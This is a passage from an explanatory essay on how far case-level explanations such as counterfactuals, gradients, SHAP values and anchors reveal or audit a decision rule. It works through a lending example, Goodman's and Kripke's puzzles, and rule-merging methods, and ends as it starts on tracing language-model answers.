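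Curved boundaries take more work. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, show that the nearest counterfactual gives a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. Suppose the approved region is convex, meaning that any applicant midway between two successful ones would also succeed. Many such surfaces then enclose the region more and more tightly. With *n* counterfactuals and *d* inputs, the share of misjudged cases shrinks roughly in proportion to

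*n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1).

Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three inputs, 32 times as many with 11, and 1,024 times as many with 21. In tests on artificial data, the error fell faster than these figures imply.

Copying a realistic model approximately seems to take only a few hundred queries. Dissanayake and Dutta trained neural networks to imitate others, using data on income, reoffending and credit. The copier got a counterfactual only when the original model gave an unfavourable outcome, just as a rejected applicant might receive one. After 400 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of real test cases, and on 91% to 96% of cases drawn evenly from the whole input space.

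An older method reached 89% to 92% on the real test cases, but it also used counterfactuals, so the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

Decision trees can be recovered exactly. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, ask for the counterfactual nearest to the middle of the input space and split the space at the cut-off it reveals. They repeat this in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, everyone in it gets the same outcome.

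Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, and possible incomes run from zero to £100,000. The observer asks about someone who earns £50,000 and learns that the outcome changes just below £30,000. Two more queries confirm that it changes nowhere else. If she learned only the outcomes, she would need about 17 queries to find the cut-off to the nearest pound, and she could not rule out other cut-offs.

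In tests, Khouna and colleagues' method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method, which required the system to disclose which branch each case had reached. Their method also works for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. In the worst case, though, the number of queries still grows steeply with the number of inputs. The method takes 127 queries for a rule that has two inputs with seven cut-offs each and alternates between approval and refusal like a chessboard. With ten such inputs, the board has over a billion squares, and the observer has to check each one.

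The number of queries needed to copy a model varies widely between studies. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which tried to copy a model. In one, about 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original on 93% of the income data. Another closely copied a simple breast cancer model with only 100 queries, using SHAP values or similar scores to decide which features to vary next. In a third, copying a photo classifier to 81% accuracy, with no photographs to start from, took 2.5 million gradient queries. Few people would call that number modest, although it was an eighth of the number required without gradients.

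Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking these results, because many studies changed several things at once. Queries also differ in how much computation they require, and a system may have to run its model many times to produce one set of SHAP values.

### What the numbers depend on

All these results assume that the observer knows the rule class. Suppose she wrongly believes that the lender with 16 possible applicants uses a conjunction. She sees one approval, with "guarantor" as the sufficient reason, and concludes that the lender approves people with a guarantor and nobody else. The explanation was true, but she will wrongly predict a refusal for the two kinds of applicant who qualify only through high income and low debt.

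Milli and colleagues found something similar when they copied photo classifiers using networks of a different design. Gradients reduced the number of queries tenfold when one design copied the other, but helped very little when the roles were reversed. For some very rich rule classes, common types of explanation provably add nothing to the outcome alone.

The explanations also have to be true. Yadav and colleagues accept that if a company answers every query from a model other than the one it uses to make decisions, no auditor can detect this by asking more questions. They suggest that the company could hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

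If the outcomes are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check some of the explanations, though confirming that a counterfactual is the *nearest* one can be very hard. Checking an anchor's precision to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while a few hundred random pairs would reveal a feature that matters in 1% of cases. An auditor who distrusts a company's anchors is therefore better off ignoring them.

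Recovering the rule exactly also requires exact explanations. Suppose the second lender rounds its counterfactual to the nearest thousand, and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £53,000 and debts of £35,000. This is true, but the changes in income and debts are now in the ratio 3 to −5 instead of 2 to −3. An observer who relies on them will draw the boundary at the wrong angle, and will wrongly predict that the lender would refuse someone with an income of £100,000 and debts of £65,000.

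Approximate copies depend less on the nearest counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta used home loan data to test several kinds of counterfactual, most of which were not the nearest. With 200 queries, the copies usually agreed with the original on about 95% of test cases, though one method lowered this to 82%. Khouna and colleagues found that two older copying methods did better without the nearest counterfactuals, perhaps because the others were more varied.

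Finally, most of the smallest numbers are possible only if the observer can choose the cases. With Milli and colleagues' algorithm, she queries pairs of almost identical inputs, and with Khouna and colleagues', she requests the nearest counterfactual within a region chosen by the algorithm. A company that sells predictions online might answer such queries, but a bank is unlikely to explain its decisions about thousands of invented people. The formulas for random cases do not require the observer to choose, but they assume that her cases are a fair sample of the people whose outcomes she wants to predict. A refused applicant gets an explanation of her own case, and if she compares it with other people's, she can use only the ones that happen to reach her.

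## The view that no number of cases is enough without prior assumptions

The methods for recovering a rule from cases all start by assuming a rule class. If an observer drops that assumption and allows that the lender may follow any rule at all, infinitely many rules fit the cases she has seen, however many there are. Philosophers made this point about cases recorded without explanations, and mathematicians have since extended it to cases that come with them.

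### Grue and quus

A gem researcher has examined hundreds of emeralds, and all of them were green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. The researcher's emeralds are all both green and grue, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after that date will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, we could define infinitely many words like this that lead to incompatible predictions.

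A lender could also have a grue-like rule, such as following its one-sentence policy until the end of 2030 and then reversing every decision. All the outcomes so far would fit this rule and the plain policy equally well. No list of past outcomes can rule out the reversal, but a true statement that a guarantor is enough *whatever the date* would.

A common reply is that "grue" is suspect because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the language we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. For someone watching a lender, this amounts to expecting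 a rule that uses income and debt in the way lending policies usually have, which is reasonable but still assumes a rule class.

Saul Kripke made a related point with arithmetic in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and we ask her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines in this way:

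*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus, and if that is what she meant, she should now answer 5.

One standard reply is that her meaning depends on how she is disposed to answer, even for sums she has never done, and she is disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are too long for her to add at all, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke also thought a disposition concerns what she *will* answer, whereas a meaning determines what she *ought* to answer.

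Kripke's sceptic grants a speaker every fact about her past behaviour and mind, and still doubts that any of them makes "plus" mean addition, so the problem isn't a shortage of evidence. An outsider watching a lender has an easier question, because she wants to know what the system will do, not what anybody meant by it. With 16 possible applicants, how the system would decide each one is its complete rule, and she could check them all. Quus is still a useful warning, since it matches addition on every case so far and departs from it later.

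### What an explanation can rule out

Goodman and Kripke discussed records of instances without explanations. An explanation contains more than an outcome, so it might exclude strange rules that outcomes alone cannot. In the version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues find that explanations usually don't exclude these rules unless the observer already knows that the actual rule is fairly simple.

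They compare two sets of rules. When the observer learns an applicant's score, she can discard every rule in her class that would have given a different score. The remaining rules are the *outcome set*. When she also gets an explanation, she can discard the rules that do not fit it, which leaves the *explanation set*.

An explanation is *informative* if it restricts what the system could do with other people. To test this, draw a random sample *S* of *n* other applicants. Let *P* be all the combinations of scores that rules in the outcome set could give them, and *E* the combinations that rules in the explanation set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

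Pr(*E* is smaller than *P*) > 0.

If *E* and *P* are the same for almost every sample of every size, the explanation is uninformative. The observer can then conclude nothing with certainty from it about anyone in the sample beyond what she could have concluded from the applicant's score alone.

An explanation that excludes only a few rules is not enough. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree with three levels of questions and reports that the gradient is zero. This excludes trees with a cut-off at exactly the applicant's income, since the score would jump there. But for every tree it excludes, another tree with a slightly different cut-off gives everyone in the sample the same score as the excluded tree does.

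The same explanation can inform one observer and not another. A gradient adds nothing if the observer knows only that the score is a polynomial. It adds information if she also knows limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients, but not if she already knows that the score is linear and what its weights are.

The table gives the main results.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the rule could be | Informative if |
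|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness, or any polynomial | The steepness has a limit and can change only gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | The rule is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when the precision is below 100% | The precision is 100%, or the rule is a tree of limited depth |
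| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when a nearer counterfactual may exist | It is truly the nearest, or the rule is a tree of limited depth |

Most of these proofs treat the inputs as continuous quantities, like exact weights or temperatures, so two random cases almost never share a value. The proofs do not directly apply to the lender with 16 possible applicants. In that example, the refused applicant's sufficient reason determines the outcomes of four applicants, even if the observer has not yet ruled out any of the 65,536 possible rules.

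### Why one gradient rules out so little

The second lender's refused applicant earns £50,000, owes £40,000 and has a score of −2. The lender reports that her score falls 3 points for each extra £10,000 of debt. Suppose the observer knows only that the score is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere.

Under a rival rule, more debt raises the score. For people with this applicant's income, the rival score is 3 × debt − 14, which also gives her −2. Its slope is +3, so the lender's explanation seems to refute it.

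But a small patch makes the rival consistent with the lender's report. In a random sample of other applicants, almost surely nobody has exactly her income and debt, so there is a gap between her and the nearest applicant. The patched rule uses the lender's true formula very close to her, the rival from the edge of the gap outwards, and a smooth curve to join the two. It has the reported score of −2 and slope of −3 at her case, yet it gives everyone else in the sample the rival's score. The same patch works for any rival and any sample, so the gradient excludes no combination of scores for the other applicants.

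Knowing a limit on how steep the score can be doesn't generally help, because the slope can still swing from −3 to +3 within a fraction of a penny. Knowing that the score is always within a hundredth of a point of some linear formula isn't enough either, because a tiny wiggle can give the curve almost any slope at one point.

In that last case, however, the scores themselves are very useful. A linear formula with two inputs has three unknown numbers, so the scores of three well-chosen applicants would nearly determine it. Günther and colleagues call an explanation uninformative when it adds no information beyond the outcome, but someone might still be able to learn the rule.

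Gradients become informative once the slope can change only gradually. If it changes by at most β per unit, the score at a distance *t* from the applicant differs from a straight-line forecast by at most β*t*²/2. Suppose the slope changes by at most 1 per £10,000. If the applicant owed £30,000 instead of £40,000, the forecast would be −2 + 3 = 1, with an error of at most 0.5. Her score would lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the observer can be certain the lender would approve her.

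### SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP values depend on more than the applicant's immediate surroundings, because they also reflect the average score and the scores of people who share at least one exact value with her. With continuous data, a random sample almost surely contains nobody like that. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny box with any score at all, and adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average, without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

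If the tree's depth is limited, it may have no endpoint left for adjusting the average. A tree with three levels, for example, has at most eight endpoints, and the sample may use all of them. The negative result is less convincing for real application forms, because many people enter exactly £30,000.

Even if an anchor has a precision of 95%, everyone in any finite sample of the people who meet its condition could be an exception. A deep tree can confine the exceptions to tiny boxes around the sampled people, so the anchor's precision is still 95% overall. A perfect anchor, by contrast, fixes the outcome for practically everyone it covers, whatever the rule class.

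A counterfactual that is just *some* case with a different outcome shows the outcome at only one point, and a complicated rule can produce any outcome at the points around it. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest whose prediction changes back a very small step away from the counterfactual. The observer could draw a wider conclusion if the lender also disclosed the counterfactual's score and a limit on how quickly scores can change. If the counterfactual scored 2, and no score could change by more than 4 points per £10,000, then everyone within £5,000 of it would get a loan.

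An observer who knows nothing about a lender's formula can still learn about other cases from a truly nearest counterfactual, because nobody closer to the applicant can have a different outcome. For the second lender's applicant, the nearest counterfactual had an income of £53,077 and debts of £35,385, which is £5,547 away in a straight line. The lender therefore refuses everyone closer to her than that.

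The search for the nearest case has to consider changes to several facts at once. A search that changes only one fact at a time is uninformative for complicated rules, because a random applicant almost never differs from her in exactly one continuous fact.

These positive results use a weak standard for what counts as informative. A counterfactual that differs from the actual case by one penny would meet it if it were the nearest one, even though it would settle almost no one's case.

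### Any finite number of explanations

Günther and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10.1 that if a type of explanation is uninformative for one of the rich rule classes in the table, any finite number of such explanations is uninformative too. For gradients, they prove this by putting a separate patch around each explained case and making the patches small enough not to overlap. Even if a million customers pooled their gradients, they would exclude only rules that their scores had already excluded.

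Anchors are a partial exception, because the theorem covers them only if they don't overlap. Suppose one anchor for refusal covers 10% of applicants with a precision of 90%, so its exceptions make up 1% of all applicants. A second anchor lies inside it and covers 2% of applicants with a precision of 50%, so its exceptions also make up 1%. All the exceptions to the larger anchor are therefore inside the smaller one, and the rest of the larger anchor, which covers 8% of applicants, has a precision of 100%.

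The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it is about certainty. If we pick 20 random people who meet the condition of the anchor with 95% precision, the chance that all 20 are exceptions is about 1 in 10²⁶, whatever rule the lender uses. The definition still counts the anchor as uninformative, because for each group of 20 there is *some* rule that would make them all exceptions. SHAP values similarly reveal the system's average score, which is a fact about the lender even though it doesn't determine the decision in anyone else's case.

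Günther and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to future research to work out what an observer could exclude with high probability after many explanations. For gradients, probability alone would not be enough, because the observer would first need another prior assumption about how likely each kind of rule was.

### Checking whether the explanations are true

The discussion so far has assumed that the explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many cases an auditor needs to check that they are. Checking explanations is a different task from learning the rule, but an observer who relies on explanations from a company she distrusts has to do both.

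In this framework, an explanation is a region around a case and a simple rule that should match the system there. Anchors fit this well, and gradients fit if we read them as a linear rule within a small ball. SHAP values do not fit, because they come with no region. The auditor gets random cases with their outcomes and explanations, and cannot choose the cases. She has to estimate the share of explanations that are bad, meaning that the simple rule is wrong for more than some chosen share of its region.

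She can test an explanation only against other cases in the region it covers. If each explanation covers one applicant in a million, even a thousand cases will probably not include two from the same region.

Pooling the evidence from many regions may not help. A lender might divide its applicants into many small groups and explain each approval with "everyone in this group gets a loan". Perhaps 10% of the people in every group are exceptions, or perhaps 20% of the people in half the groups are exceptions and the other groups have none. An auditor who sees one person from each group will find about 10% exceptions either way. But if she counts an explanation as bad when it is wrong for more than 15% of its group, none of the explanations are bad under the first possibility and half are bad under the second. The proof constructs similar pairs of possibilities that she can't tell apart even when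 she sees several people from each group.

The number of cases she needs is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases that each explanation covers. This is a worst-case result, meaning that any auditing method fails for some system and some set of anchors. It also assumes that she wants a fairly exact estimate, with tolerances below 1/48, and that the regions are small compared with those tolerances.

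The constants leave a very wide range for the number of cases an auditor needs. Suppose each explanation covers one applicant in a million, the tolerances are 1%, and an explanation is bad if it is wrong for more than 2% of its region. The constants in the proof then imply that an auditor with about 13,000 cases can still have at least a one-in-three chance of failing. The guarantee for the auditing method that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose requires several quadrillion cases for 95% confidence.

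They argue that regions are often tiny when a system has many inputs. Their example uses three spheres, one inside another, in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each input. The system gives one outcome on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite outcome on the middle one. Consider a linear explanation that holds within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. They state that it must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or cover at most

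3^(1 − *d*)

of all cases. With 20 inputs, that is less than one in a billion.

One step of the proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction, so the argument supports only a weaker limit, which is about 1% of cases when there are 20 inputs. That limit also shrinks exponentially as inputs are added. The example needs at least five inputs and spheres that almost touch. With 20 inputs, the gaps between the spheres are less than a millionth of the radius, and a lender's data need not look like that.

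Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be audited when the data are a table with few columns. The first lender's anchor "no guarantor, high debt" covers four of the 16 possible kinds of applicant. If all 16 are equally common, about 25 of 100 random cases will test it. Their claim that groups of users can never audit explanations is too strong for a system like this, though it may well be right for one that classifies photographs.

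### Where knowledge of the rule class could come from

The theorems about recovering rules are compatible with the theorems about uninformative explanations. An observer can recover a linear classifier from one nearest counterfactual because she knows beforehand that it is linear. She can recover a network with one hidden layer from gradients because she knows that it has this form, and her search ends when she has found all its units. If she assumes only that the score is differentiable, the patching argument applies to every gradient she collects. The method that recovers decision trees exactly requires counterfactuals that are truly the nearest. These are informative for trees of any depth, so the method doesn't need a limit on depth.

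The two camps disagree about what an observer is entitled to assume. If a lender's managers wrote the policy, Goodman's idea of entrenchment gives the observer good reason to expect a short rule in familiar terms. It gives her less reason to expect one from a model that a computer fitted to thousands of past loans, because the fitting need not favour rules that people would find natural.

The lender could disclose what type of model it uses. If it discloses that the model is a tree with at most five levels, the observer knows that there are at most 32 endpoints. SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals then become informative, although SHAP values and imperfect anchors may still exclude very little. Gradients remain uninformative because a tree's score changes only in steps, so the gradient is almost always zero. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations with such information.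 This disclosure is itself a partial rule-level explanation, so the case-level explanations are useful only in combination with it. It also has to be true, and customers would struggle to confirm it from decisions alone, because nearly all of them would see no difference if the tree had a sixth level that affected one applicant in a million.

Testing whether the score changes smoothly has a similar problem, because a spike can lie between any two test points. Someone with access to the model may be able to prove that its gradient is stable near a particular case. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative if it comes with a guaranteed distance within which it changes only gradually, even if the score could change erratically elsewhere. The lender would have to supply that guarantee with each explanation.

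An observer who accepts high probability instead of certainty can test a guess without knowing the rule class. Suppose she writes down her guess at the lender's rule, and it then correctly predicts 299 randomly chosen decisions. A guess that misjudged at least 1% of applicants would have less than a 5% chance of doing this. This holds for any rule the lender might use, as long as the rule stays the same and future applicants resemble the ones in her sample. The test can't reveal whether the lender will reverse its decisions after 2030. She also needs a good guess to begin with, and without some rule class nothing guarantees that she will find one.

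Direct access to the model removes most of these obstacles. An auditor could read the depth of a tree from the file and test an anchor on invented applicants who meet its condition, instead of waiting for real ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think a third-party auditor with more access is the only way forward for complex systems. The auditor would not have to publish the model. If she confirmed that the tree had no more than five levels, customers could rely on that when interpreting their own explanations.

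## Choosing and combining case explanations

Four well-chosen explanations reveal the first lender's whole rule, but ten badly chosen ones may not. Some researchers therefore care more about which cases an observer sees and how she combines them than about how many she sees.

### Why random cases miss rare branches

The first lender approves one in eight of its possible applicants on high income and low debt alone, without a guarantor. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, the chance that *n* random cases include none of these applicants is (7/8)ⁿ, which is still 26% after ten cases. An observer who sees none of them sees only approvals with a guarantor and refusals without one. She needs 23 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception to this pattern.

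To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch of the rule that affects one case in a thousand, someone needs 2,995 cases, or roughly three divided by the branch's share of cases. If the rule has ten separate branches of that size, a 95% chance of seeing them all requires about 5,300 cases.

Explanations can show her which cases to sample. Suppose the lender explains a refusal with the sufficient reason "no guarantor, high debt". A sufficient reason contains no unnecessary facts, so lacking a guarantor can't be enough for a refusal, and the lender must approve somebody without one. If she then samples only applicants without a guarantor, one in four comes from the missing branch, and the chance that ten cases include none from that branch falls from 26% to 6%.

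### Picking cases that cover many features

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of anchors, introduced a well-known way to choose case explanations automatically. Its main method, LIME, explains one case by making many altered copies of it, running the model on them, and fitting a simple weighted formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The formula's weights are the explanation. A second method, submodular pick, selects a few of these explanations to show to people who won't read many.

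It arranges the explanations in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A feature's importance is the square root of its total weight, ignoring signs, across all the cases. The algorithm repeatedly picks the case whose explanation adds the most total importance from features not yet mentioned. In the paper's example of five documents and five words, two documents cover every word but one. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but this method always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage.

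The paper tested the method on pairs of models that looked equally accurate, one of which would do worse on new data because it relied more on misleading features. A simulated user that distrusted those features picked the better model more often when shown selected cases than when shown random ones, especially when it saw only a few.

The method reduces how much the user has to read, but it still has to explain every case before it can choose any, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that explaining one prediction of a large image classifier takes about ten minutes, so choosing among 1,000 photographs would take about a week.

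A selection of cases can also mention every feature and still miss part of the rule. If we apply the same method to the first lender's sufficient reasons, two refused applicants with the reasons "no guarantor, low income" and "no guarantor, high debt" give full coverage, because these reasons together mention all three facts that matter. Adding an approved applicant would not increase coverage.

### What averages lose

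The most common way to combine explanations is to average them. An analyst calculates SHAP values for many cases, drops the minus signs, and takes the mean for each feature. For the first lender, the averages are 0.375 for the guarantor, 0.125 each for income and debt, and 0 for being an existing customer. If the analyst kept the signs, every average would be zero, because the positive and negative contributions would cancel out.

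The ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the facts combine. A stricter lender might approve only people who have a guarantor and also have high income or low debt. Its rule produces the same four averages, but the two lenders disagree about four of the 16 kinds of applicant.

Gradients have the same problem. Suppose the formula is *x*₁ × *x*₂, and each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gradient for *x*₁ equals *x*₂, so it is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The mean gradient is zero for both inputs, which suggests that neither matters. The mean absolute gradient is 1 for both, but it is also 1 for both inputs in *x*₁ + *x*₂. The individual gradients distinguish the two formulas, since they vary for the product but are the same everywhere for the sum.

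*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) demonstrates the cancellation with the formula *x*₁² × *x*₂ × (1 + *x*₃), where *x*₃ averages −1, so the last factor averages zero. Changing *x*₁ changes the result in almost any single case, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards, but the average curve for *x*₁ is flat. Models trained on noisy data from the formula also had nearly flat average curves.

### When a zero average shows that a feature is unused

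*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a feature can be a mistake even if its SHAP value is exactly zero for every real case. Analysts often treat features with a small average SHAP value as unimportant, and some discard them.

Their main example is a function whose data lie on a ring, but a small scoring table works the same way. Suppose a lender has three equally common kinds of applicant: working renters, working homeowners, and students who live with their parents.

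| Housing | Score if working | Score if a student |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 2 | 5 (no such applicants) |
| Owns | 3 | 0 (no such applicants) |
| Lives with parents | 3 (no such applicants) | 2 |

With a pass mark of 3, the lender approves working homeowners and refuses working renters, so housing affects the decision. Yet housing has a SHAP value of zero for all three kinds of applicant.

For a working renter, we start from the average score, 7/3. If we learn first that she rents, the expected score rises to 3, because the usual version of SHAP fills in her job status without regard to her housing and so includes student renters, who don't exist but would score 5. If we learn it last, when we already know that she works, the expected score falls from 8/3 to 2. The changes, +2/3 and −2/3, average to zero, so including student renters hides the effect of housing on real applicants' scores.

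Shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values fixes this problem. It pairs housing entries with random job entries, so the data includes both student renters and student homeowners. In the example, the average absolute SHAP value for housing rises from 0 to about 0.44.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a system ignores a feature across all the combinations that shuffling can produce if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every one of them. The first lender already has applicants of all 16 kinds, so the zero for being an existing customer is trustworthy without shuffling. For complicated rules, though, zeros in a finite number of cases cannot give the same certainty, because Günther and colleagues' theorem about multiple explanations also covers SHAP values.

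They also prove a result for averages that are small but not zero. If a system has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average after shuffling is at most ε, then some rule that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the system of less than

*d*² × ε.

A similar guarantee, with an added error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values. The guarantee is demanding, since with 20 features it keeps the mean squared difference below 0.01 only if the average is at most 0.000025. It also applies to the shuffled population, in which realistic applicants may be a small minority, so the simpler rule could do much worse for them. Conversely, a large average after shuffling may reflect only combinations of feature values that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for removing features, and offer theirs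 as a correction for people who already rely on SHAP.

Other measures of importance can make an unused feature look important. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calculates several kinds of importance from exactly known formulas. A feature that is not in the formula but is correlated with one that is has no importance once the other features are known. It still helps to predict the result by itself, so a measure applied to one feature at a time gives it a positive score. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender uses postcodes has to choose a measure that fits that question.

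### Averaging within groups

An average loses less information when its cases are similar. Changing income alone reverses the first lender's decision for only four of the 16 kinds of applicant, but those four make up half of the applicants without a guarantor. In the product *x*₁ × *x*₂, the slope for *x*₁ is always +1 when *x*₂ is +1 and always −1 when *x*₂ is −1, so averaging separately for each value of *x*₂ recovers the information lost in the overall average.

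Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, combine case explanations for a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. They sort pieces of text by what the customer is doing, such as stating a preferred hotel area. For each kind of action, they combine the scores showing which words pushed the detector towards "AI" or "human", and keep the highest-scoring words. For a new message, their method identifies the actions and adds up the stored scores for them. They chose this approach because averages over a whole dataset have little relevance to an individual prediction.

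The difficulty is knowing how to group the cases. Splitting the first lender's applicants by customer status would give two identical sets of averages, with no indication that they should be split by guarantor instead.

### Merging case rules

If each explanation is a rule, such as "no guarantor, high debt: refuse", an algorithm can merge the rules instead of averaging numbers. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with one rule for each explained case and proceed as follows:

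1. Find the two sets of rules that overlap most in the cases they cover. At the start, each set contains a single rule.
2. Where their rules agree on the outcome, join them by loosening the conditions. "Aged 50 or over and an office clerk: deny" and "aged 40 or over: deny" become "aged 40 or over: deny".
3. Where they disagree, keep the rule that matches the model better and cut back the other one.
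4. Accept the merge if the result strikes a better balance between accuracy and simplicity. Otherwise, try the next pair.
5. When no merge helps, discard the rules that match the model least well.

Joining two rules drops any condition that appears in only one of them. The first lender's two reasons for refusal, "no guarantor, low income" and "no guarantor, high debt", would become "refuse everyone without a guarantor", which is wrong for anyone in that group who qualifies on income and debt. Its two reasons for approval have no condition in common, so joining them would produce "approve everyone". The check in step 4 is meant to reject merges like these, but it can do so only if the data include enough of the people whom the new rule gets wrong. GLocalX merges rules using batches of 128 cases, and 88% of such batches would contain nobody from a branch that affects one case in a thousand.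 Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that poor rules can survive because they did well on a single batch.

Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules give the same outcome as the model. For a random forest that predicts reoffending, GLocalX reduced 1,515 case rules to six, with a fidelity of 87%. Using all 1,515 rules without merging them gave only 66%. In this test, using more rules lowered fidelity because rules that were accurate near one case gave wrong answers elsewhere.

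Across eight combinations of model and dataset, GLocalX produced 2 to 26 rules, with fidelity from 76% to 91%. It beat the unmerged rules every time. Overall, it did no better than a small decision tree trained directly on the model's outcomes, which won four of the eight comparisons but had more rules. Starting GLocalX from a random subset of the case rules, in some tests as few as 1% of them, reduced fidelity only slightly.

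Even six rules can give conflicting predictions for the same case. For a 30-year-old man charged with a minor offence, who has no earlier offences and has never been in prison, one of the six rules predicts that he will not reoffend and three others predict that he will. GLocalX resolves such conflicts by using whichever rule has been most accurate, so a reader also needs to know each rule's accuracy.

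*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from SHAP values and similar scores. For each outcome, the algorithm finds sets of features that are often important together, draws boxes around the cases that share them, and keeps a small number of boxes that cover all the cases. It was tested on 700 neural networks trained on 14 datasets. On 13 of the datasets, its rules did better on average than the same number of anchors, which sometimes left an outcome with no rule. But the algorithm ignores any set of features that is important in fewer than 1% of the cases with a given outcome, so it can easily miss a rare branch.

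*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) merges sufficient reasons instead. The classifier it explains labels items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the words in each item and its neighbours. On benchmark data, the method needed up to 83.8% fewer rules than LogicXGNN, an earlier rule-extraction method, and its rules matched the classifier's decisions up to 30.2% better.

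These rules depend on the classifier because their conditions concern which words appear in an item's *explanation*, and finding that explanation requires knowing the classifier's decision. So someone with only the rules and a new paper could not work out the paper's label.

### Keeping a few explanations intact

Another option is to keep a few of the original explanations and discard the rest. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) treats each explanation as a small formula that can make predictions about other cases. It tries every formula on every case and records the errors. It then selects formulas one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the predictions when each case uses the selected formula that predicts it best.

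The product *x*₁ × *x*₂ shows why this can work where averaging fails. The gradient at (1, 1) gives the straight-line formula *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is right for three of the four possible inputs. The gradient at (−1, −1) gives −*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1, which is also right for three, including the one that the first formula gets wrong. The two explanations together therefore give the right answer for every input, provided we know which to use for each.

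In tests on several datasets, about five selected explanations predicted the model's outputs as well as the full set of 500 did, and sometimes better. This suggests that the choice of explanations matters more than their number, at least for the person reading them, though the algorithm still had hundreds to choose from. If a branch affects one case in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no cases from it. Even if the sample includes one, its explanation will be among the last selected because it helps with so few cases.

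Seppäläinen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with four groups of cases, each following its own linear formula. The selected explanations closely matched the four formulas, and the method assigned most new cases to the right formula. In tests like this, errors can come from the explanation method or from the model, which may not have learned the true formula from the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates these two sources by running each of its artificial tests twice, once on the true formula and once on a model trained to imitate it.

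Matching new cases to explanations is harder with real data. ExplainReduce gives each new case the explanation that worked best for the most similar earlier case. On census income data, a single linear formula for everybody predicted the model's outputs for new people better than the full set of local explanations did. The local explanations were more accurate for people already in the data, whose best explanation the method could look up.

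## Language models: from one explained answer to a general mechanism

Matching a new case to an old explanation is especially hard when the system is a language model, because the new case can be any text. The developer has the model's complete rule, which consists of the code and billions of learned weights and determines everything except the random draw that picks each fragment of text. But nobody can read from the weights what the model will do in general. Nobody can test every input either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten fragments. Researchers therefore explain single answers and look for mechanisms that also appear elsewhere.

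### Tracing one answer

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on a method for this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

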